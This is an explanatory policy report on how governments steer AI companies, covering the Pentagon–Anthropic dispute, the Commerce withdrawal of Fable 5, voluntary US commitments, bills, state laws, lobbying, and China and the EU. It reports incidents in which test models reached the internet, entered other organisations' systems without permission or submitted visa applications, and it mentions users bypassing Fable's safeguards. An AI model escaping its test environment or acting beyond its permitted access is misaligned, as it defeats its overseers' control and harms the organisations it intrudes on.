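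Anthropic's best argument is that it hid nothing. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov under the two prohibitions since March 2025, and had not identified any supply chain risk before March 2026. When the Pentagon wanted different terms, Anthropic declined to sell on those terms and offered to help it leave. If the government can treat that as a security threat, a supplier has little room to negotiate. (Whether a company should refuse on grounds of conscience is a separate matter from whether the government may punish it for refusing.)

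I would draw the line roughly where the two rulings together leave it. The Pentagon has a strong claim to decide what runs on its own systems, but a weak claim to decide whom its suppliers deal with elsewhere.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June had a much larger effect than the Pentagon's designation, because it stopped Anthropic from selling its newest models to anyone. The order named only foreign nationals, but it included those inside the United States, so Americans lost access too. A website can block visitors from a particular country fairly easily, because internet addresses give a rough location, but they don't show whether a customer in Chicago holds a French passport.

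The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that act, Commerce can privately tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never used one so broadly before.

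If Commerce did rely on this power, its case was disputable. The reported worry was that users could get around Fable's safeguards and find flaws in software, which has no obvious connection to weapons of mass destruction. But Congress gave Commerce wide discretion over exports and exempted most decisions under the act from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

Anthropic had little reason to test any of this in court. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin had taken about as long to grant a preliminary injunction, on 26 March, and more than five months to reach a final ruling. A company without its best product loses sales every day it waits for a judge, so it will usually try to satisfy the officials instead.

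Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. The timing makes this plausible, and Commerce encouraged the suspicion by giving no explanation. However, Amazon's researchers had reported a specific problem with Fable, and officials let the model return once Anthropic had built a filter against it. Officials who wanted revenge would probably have waited longer to let it return.

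### What else can the government use?

The government has tools besides procurement and export controls, but most are slower, and some would need a new law.

| Lever | What it can compel | What it can't compel |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Contract terms, from companies that want the business; removal of a product from government systems | A sale by a company that is willing to lose the business |
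| Export controls | An immediate end to foreign access, which may mean an end to all access | Development of a new model; the return of weights that people have already downloaded |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders; information about an industry | Probably not a product that the company doesn't already supply |
| Licensing | Tests and safeguards before training or release, if Congress requires them | Development by a company that decides not to apply |
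| Liability | Payment for harm, which gives companies a reason to be careful | Fast action, or usually any particular design |
| Equity stake | Whatever the shares or the purchase agreement allow, such as a veto over certain decisions | Day-to-day control, if the stake is small and passive |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that Congress renews periodically, comes closest to letting the government order a company to build something. The president can use it to make a company accept government orders and put them ahead of other customers' orders. This works well for products a factory already makes, such as steel plate or vaccines. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item.

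Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were regular terms of sale. Hegseth could have replied that Claude Gov already existed, and that he wanted Anthropic to delete two clauses, not make a new product. That reply would be reasonable if he only wanted the contract changed, but much weaker if he wanted Anthropic to specially train a version of Claude to control weapons.

Presidents can't give themselves stronger powers just because there is an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

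Congress has also passed no law that requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Such a law could give the government more control over development than any of its present powers. Regulators must already approve new medicines and aircraft designs before companies can sell them, and they can withhold approval until a company fixes a fault.

A developer that expects to be liable for the damage its model does will spend more on preventing it, but the developer chooses how. Courts may take years to decide who caused the harm, and a small developer may go bankrupt before it can pay.

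Buying shares may give the government little control over a company. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to have no seat on the board. Two months earlier, it had gained more control over US Steel without buying an ordinary stake. It approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel in return for a "golden share", which gives the president a veto over specific decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could in principle include a veto over releasing a model, but the developer would have to agree to it, or need something from the government badly enough to accept it.

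### Can officials decide how a model is built?

The Pentagon put great pressure on Anthropic but did not get the company's two clauses removed. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The designation began late in that quarter, and revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute, but the company could evidently afford to refuse.

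Commerce had more success in June, when Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that it would not otherwise have built so soon. The circumstances differed in ways that probably mattered. Anthropic could not sell its best model until officials were satisfied. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix one known weakness, and both sides could test whether it had. The request also suited Anthropic, which already wanted a model that criminals could not misuse.

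Even then, Anthropic's engineers designed the filter. The officials acted more like building inspectors, who can refuse a certificate until the builder fixes the stairs but don't draw the plans. Officials who keep refusing approval can still have a lot of influence over what a company builds next.

The government would find it harder to direct the training itself. Developers shape a model through examples and feedback and then test the result, so specifying a behaviour doesn't guarantee it. If Amodei is right that Claude can't yet control weapons reliably, a government order won't make it reliable. A developer that disagrees with an order could also do the work slowly or badly, and officials without access to the training process might struggle to tell.

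American courts have never settled how far the government can go in forcing a company to write software. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing among other things that code is speech, which the government can't compel. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

Officials can often avoid the problem by going to a competitor. The Pentagon did not need to change Anthropic's mind if other developers would accept "all lawful use". This works only if several companies have good enough models. If one company were far ahead, the Pentagon would find it much harder to switch developers, and the Defense Production Act would look more attractive.

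A government can also influence companies it never threatens. Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement applies to every developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon, and some may now leave out restrictions they would once have included. Outsiders can't measure this, because a company has no reason to announce a safeguard it decided not to propose.

### Orders for one company and rules for all

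In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth's January memorandum set a general rule for every supplier of AI services, and a company that disliked it could decline the work. The designation applied only to Anthropic and carried a penalty that was not in the memorandum. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts the designation with the ordinary way of ending a contract, which the Pentagon could have used instead.

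Decisions about a single company have advantages over legislation. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, faster than any legislature could have passed a law. Officials can also keep the details of a security flaw secret while the company fixes it, and they can reverse a mistake quickly.

Other companies don't learn the rule from a one-off private directive, and Just Security points out that such directives also leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. OpenAI or Google could not have known from the June order which weaknesses would get their own models withdrawn. Companies may therefore avoid anything that might annoy an official, including public criticism. A decision's effects also extend beyond its legal limits. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely,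 according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Anthropic's competitors seem to have understood that the government could treat them the same way. Technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity, even though other developers stood to gain the Pentagon's business.

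A general rule would treat these companies alike and let them plan. It would also take longer to make, and AI might change so fast that parts of the rule were out of date by the time it took effect. The June executive order and the accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September don't provide such a rule, because both are voluntary.

Congress could combine the two approaches by giving an agency emergency power to withdraw a model, provided the agency promptly gives its reasons and a court can review them within days. Under such a law, Commerce could still have had Fable 5 switched off that evening in June, but it would then have had to tell Anthropic what was wrong and explain why the same test did not apply to the other models in which Anthropic said it could find the same flaws.

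## Why are most US federal rules for AI companies voluntary?

Federal safety rules for AI companies are mostly voluntary because Congress has never passed a law making them compulsory, and a president has limited power to bind private companies without one. Trump has also said that AI companies should police themselves. During 2026 his administration invited them to show it new models early, hire outside auditors and report accidents quickly. A company that agrees makes a *voluntary commitment*, a public promise that no law obliges it to keep.

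It is a little odd that the administration has been unwilling to write rules for all AI companies, given that it forced one company to take Fable 5 off the market in an evening.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. Companies didn't have to pass the tests or get permission to release the model. Most of the order was addressed to government agencies, according to AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

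Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His own order of June 2026 brought back federal review of models before release, which PPC Land describes as a "full circle". That description is only partly right, because Biden required companies to report on tests they ran themselves, while Trump invited them to let the government do its own testing.

### The order of 2 June 2026

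Officials became more interested in testing after Anthropic built Mythos, a model very good at finding software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to their concern, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). By May the White House had drafted an order under which developers could give the government up to 90 days' access to such models before release.

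*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing on 21 May. Trump called it off hours beforehand. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, attributes this to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar". Defense One blames industry complaints of overregulation more generally. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (Binary Breakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI.

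Twelve days later Trump signed a very similar order in private. The main change was from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14.

The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. A developer first asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials then run classified tests of how well the model can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer and the government choose trusted partners who get the model before the public does. An electricity company, for example, could use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own network before criminals had a model as capable.

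Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers can't train a model to pass tests they have never seen, and foreign governments don't learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But outsiders can't check whether the threshold is in the right place. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but helped people make a biological weapon would not qualify.

A developer can decline to take part without penalty. The order's text in the Federal Register does not authorise agencies to impose licensing, but it does not forbid it either, although Defense One reports that it does. A later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still use its export powers against Fable.

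Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President JD Vance's counsel, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger argument, because officials still decide which models qualify and companies still fear that the voluntary system will become compulsory. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also noted that the order creates a lot of permanent administrative structure for a voluntary scheme. Once the NSA has a test and staff to run it, Congress could make the process mandatory with a short bill.

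### The September accord

Over the summer, AI companies disclosed a series of alarming accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also reported that models had gone beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

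The administration, which prefers to call AI "super intelligence", responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk. Amazon and Microsoft, which host many of the leading models, did not sign, although Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day.

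Under the accord, each company should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards. They should also stop it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
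- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks operate under a similar arrangement, but their regulators can inspect, fine or close them. The accord has no regulator, inspector or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked him why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

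Amodei and Sacks, who have very different views of AI risk, both welcomed it. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that a vague reference to future "laws or regulations" keeps tougher rules possible.

The promises have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor could face legal action. A company that hired a weak auditor probably would not. The independence of the board committee may also vary between companies. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can remove directors.

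After the State Department found that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies in October to report and immediately fix any such behaviour. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The officials in charge warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but didn't say how they would respond to such a failure.

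The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is building the system companies will use to report incidents.

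On 3 December the White House announced the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each of the six companies should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about board committees is softer, as the companies "will aim to" convene them by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had examined a model.

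### What Congress has tried

Members of both parties have proposed binding rules. In early June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal framework for AI and override some state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

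Senate negotiators worked on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. The draft would also override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the negotiations had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

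While the executives were at the White House, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to show the board new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

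Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China.

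One senator can stop a bill this way, so we can't tell from this episode how a full vote would have gone. Cruz's complaint about haste was also fair, since the bill didn't have a number yet. Some Republicans also want binding rules. Josh Hawley argued that day in the *Washington Post* for mandatory national security testing before release.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Cruz will no longer chair his committee, but Trump can still veto whatever they pass.

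### What the states require

California and New York already have binding laws for frontier AI companies. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

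New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are small for the companies concerned. By the end of March, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The laws probably influence companies more through publicity and the lawsuits that might follow if a company ignored its own published plan.

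Since the main American developers work in California or sell there, these laws have much of the effect of a modest national law, which is one reason overriding them is so controversial. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). An executive order can't override a state law, so Trump needs either Congress or a judge to do it.

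| Measure | Can it bind companies? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | Yes, on reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Trump's June order | No | In effect |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December |
| Great American AI Act | Yes | Draft; not law |
| Bipartisan Senate bill | Yes | Stalled before the election |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Yes | Blocked by Cruz on 29 September |
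| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Yes, on states | Not passed; the Justice Department is backing a lawsuit |

### Do officials know too little to write rules?

Companies know much more about their models than officials do, and the government has had trouble hiring people who could narrow the gap. The US Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025 to recruit technical staff, had hired only ten people by late May, according to Defense One. Officials who don't understand a technology can easily write a rule that is expensive to follow but protects nobody.

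This helps to explain why the accord leaves each company to write its own standards, but not why nobody can punish a company that ignores them. Regulators who know little about a technology have a good reason to require information about it. Aviation regulators, for example, learn a great deal from the accident reports that airlines have to file. Warner's board could have received incident reports from its first day without knowing how to train a model. California's officials presumably know no more about AI than federal officials do, yet California has compulsory reporting.

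The government may even know more about hacking than AI developers do. The NSA has decades of experience attacking computer systems, and it chose to use that experience in a scheme that is voluntary for developers.

### The race with China

Trump and Cruz have both cited competition with China, and they have a point about the length of the testing period. Epoch AI's May estimate for open-weight models suggests that the American lead is about four months. If so, a 90-day wait could use up three-quarters of it, Warner's 45 days more than a third, and the June order's 30 days a quarter.

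The setback would be smaller than these figures suggest, because developers already test their models before release and could often give officials access at the same time. A delayed release also doesn't stop a company from working on its next model. Still, someone who really feared losing to China would have good reason to prefer 30 days to 90.

The same fear of losing the lead to China gives much less reason to oppose incident reports or audits with penalties, which take some staff time but need not delay a release. The administration also accepted a delay when it was worried enough to withdraw Fable, and nobody in the government seems to have thought this would give China the lead.

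### The belief that early rules do harm

In the June order, Trump wrote that his administration refused "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise legislation. Many people with no money in AI agree with them that it is too early for detailed rules.

Biden's order, for example, set its threshold by the amount of computation used in training. Developers soon found that they could also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer before responding, but the computation this used did not count towards the threshold. A law with the same threshold would have taken much longer to change than an executive order did.

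This is an argument for flexible rules, though, and Congress could write a flexible law. It could tell an agency to update the threshold every year, or require companies to report accidents of any kind.

The administration's behaviour also only partly fits this belief. It has opposed state rules as well as federal ones, as a sincere opponent of early regulation would. But it has ordered a company to withdraw its best product and tried to keep its customers away, which people who think government should leave a young industry alone don't usually do. Trump's officials seem to object more to general rules than to government power. Voluntary rules suit a president who likes to deal with companies one at a time, since he can praise those that cooperate and threaten the rest.

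### Lobbying and election money

The events of May are the best evidence that the industry influenced a federal rule. Companies complained, Sacks reportedly intervened, and the early-access period fell by two-thirds. The intervention required personal access to the president. Campaign money may help to buy such access, but Sacks already had it.

The companies also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposed strict AI regulation and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which is part of that network.

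Together the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the campaign records examined in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in Manhattan who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

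Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million and had $34 million in the bank. The known total for the two networks is now at least $58.1 million, excluding Public First's general election spending. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

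*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure, but that figure covers both the AI and cryptocurrency industries. By the morning after the election, the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

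Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as did the South Carolina candidate the super PACs backed most heavily in the general election. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that groups favouring AI safety had done well overall.

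Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger about data centres helped some Democrats. But Democrats did very well in the election generally, so anyone who had backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose most of them. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters rejected the industry's views on AI, or that its money had no effect.

Political spending can influence legislation without winning elections. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. It's hard to know how many have done so. Hochul signed the RAISE Act months before the primary, even though Leading the Future was already campaigning against Bores.

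The companies' public position also doesn't fit this explanation well. By September their leaders were asking for regulation, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes their warnings "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks, even though the draft would have let the government block its models. If companies simply got the policies they asked for, Congress would probably have passed some regulation.

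OpenAI had its own reasons for supporting a federal law. In June it published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, as Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology explains. A company that already has to obey California's law gives up little by accepting the same rules nationally, and it gets one set of rules instead of many. If the bill never passes, supporting it creates no new obligations for the company.

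### Capture or agreement?

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. It can lead to strict rules as well as the lenient ones people usually imagine. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. A $50 million licence, for example, would be a minor expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business. Critics can therefore accuse the industry of capture whether rules are weak or strict, which makes the accusation hard to disprove.

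A captured official and one who honestly agrees with the industry may sign the same order. To tell them apart, we need cases where the industry wants something the official's stated principles don't support. An official who cares about beating China should resist a company that wants to sell advanced chips there. An official who thinks it is too early for rules should oppose one that mainly burdens small competitors, even if the largest companies ask for it.

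The reason an official changed position also matters. Trump may have been persuaded on the merits if Sacks showed him evidence that a 90-day window would delay American models. If he cancelled the signing only because important people were unhappy, that looks more like capture. Nobody has published what Sacks told him. This would be easier to judge if officials had to record their meetings with companies and give reasons for changing a draft.

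The available evidence suggests that the industry has strong influence over the government but has not fully captured it. The industry got a shorter testing period, but not the 14 days that some had asked for, and the NSA kept the power to decide which models count. The accord fits capture better. Johnson called it a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry", and it contains nothing that a company would find hard to accept. But a captured government would not have pulled Fable from sale or fought Anthropic in two courts, unless Anthropic's competitors had captured it. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case, which makes capture by competitors less likely.

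Officials will soon have a chance to show their independence as the accord's deadlines arrive. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, or hires one that finds nothing wrong after a cursory audit, the task force can name the company publicly, ask Congress for a penalty or drop the matter.

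## Who governs AI in China, Europe and countries without leading AI companies?

In China, the Communist Party can block almost anything an AI company does, but leaves many decisions to the companies. The European Union (EU) has a detailed AI law, which it has to apply mostly to American companies. Most other countries can choose which foreign models to use, but can't make sure those models stay available.

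Chinese and American developers build similar models, so the technology alone can't explain why their governments control them so differently. The law professor Anu Bradford's well-known comparison, in her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, describes American digital regulation as market-driven, Chinese as state-driven and European as rights-driven. In a review also titled *Digital Empires*, Raustiala (2024) adds that Korea, Japan and Taiwan matter too, especially in making chips. Bradford's labels are a better guide to what each government favours than to what happens in a particular case. For example, the American government ordered Fable 5 withdrawn, and Chinese companies give away some of their best models.

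### How China steers its AI companies

China has no general AI law. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included one, but the 2025 plan left it out. Companies instead face narrower rules, mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator that answers to both the Communist Party and the state.

Since March 2022, companies in China have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Rules that took effect in August 2023 added a security assessment for public chatbots and similar services. Much of the assessment concerns the model's output, which must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, encourage anyone to overthrow the government.

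A 2024 technical standard turned this into a test. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones, which included questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

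The state also invests in AI companies, often through local governments. In January 2025 it set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. That is a lot for a start-up but much less than the largest companies spend. A month later, Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud computing.

Officials sometimes take a small stake in a company to gain a say in how it is run. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The law also requires private companies to accommodate the organisations that Communist Party members form within them. Party organisations have a formal role in major decisions at state-owned companies, but usually have much less say over a private company's products.

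Beijing can also block foreign deals. In 2020, when Trump was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a veto over the sale. This power may extend to companies that have moved abroad. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

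### Is the party simply in command?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, paid for its early models with money from his hedge fund. President Xi Jinping invited him to a meeting of leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had become famous. DeepSeek therefore doesn't fit well with a common view of Chinese AI, expressed by the London research institute Chatham House, which contrasts China's "state-directed AI labs" with the private companies that make the main decisions elsewhere.

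Chinese companies have also made different choices about open weights. DeepSeek published R1's weights, while Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued for years that closed models were better. Baidu changed course in 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time, for its own cloud service. The companies would probably have behaved more alike if the Communist Party had been deciding this for them.

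Companies can influence the rules too. The CAC's first draft of the 2023 rules required everything a chatbot produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After companies and academics objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted models that companies don't offer to the public in China, so a company can train a model, or use one internally, without registering it.

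Even direct pressure from Chinese officials doesn't always work. In 2025 they encouraged companies to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, but DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia's chips to train its next model after Huawei's failed.

None of this shows that a company could defy the party on an issue the party cared about. Releasing open weights spread Chinese technology around the world, so officials had little reason to object. Singh and Reuel note that states and AI companies often strengthen each other, and in those cases it's hard to tell which would prevail if they disagreed.

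Earlier fights suggest the party would win. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ten days later, the authorities halted a stock market listing that would have raised about $37 billion for Ant, his payments company. Ma later gave up control of Ant. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York despite the CAC's concerns. Within days the CAC ordered Chinese app stores to remove Didi's app, and later fined the company about $1.2 billion.

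Trump's government also punished Anthropic after a public disagreement, but Anthropic sued and won part of its case. A Chinese company has no realistic chance of getting a court to overrule the party leadership, and newspapers that wanted to take its side would face censorship. Institutions make the most difference when a company challenges the government in this way. Chinese companies can make many technical and commercial decisions, but only as long as the party tolerates it.

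Publishing a model's weights loosens the party's control over content outside China. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions about subjects China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Beijing could still stop companies from publishing their next models.

### What Europe requires of model makers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications. It also sets rules for companies that make general-purpose models, wherever those companies are based.

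These companies must document how their models work. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained each model on, as OPI, Greece's copyright agency, explains. Makers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and assess and reduce the "systemic" risks it creates. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

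Most leading companies have agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they are obeying the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese companies were among the first signatories, and the Commission's list still includes none of the leading Chinese developers. Meta and the Chinese developers must still obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe, but they have to show that they are doing so in some other way.

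The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other uses of AI. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, test models and order companies to reduce risks. The Commission says the office can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of $30 billion could therefore be fined up to $900 million, far more than California can fine a company for a violation.

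### What the EU delayed

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The package postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Rules for hiring software and similar systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. The rules were postponed because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

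The package made some rules tougher. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had been investigating X since January over such images made with its Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also gave the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over products built on their maker's own model, such as ChatGPT.

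In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that a delay doesn't fix this. The delay makes less difference to the frontier companies. It doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.

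The office has used those powers cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including how many had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that month urging EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or withdrawals.

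### Can Europe set rules for other countries' companies?

Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's ability to set standards for the rest of the world. Other governments may copy European laws, or companies may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Chatham House judges that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI", partly because governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States and China.

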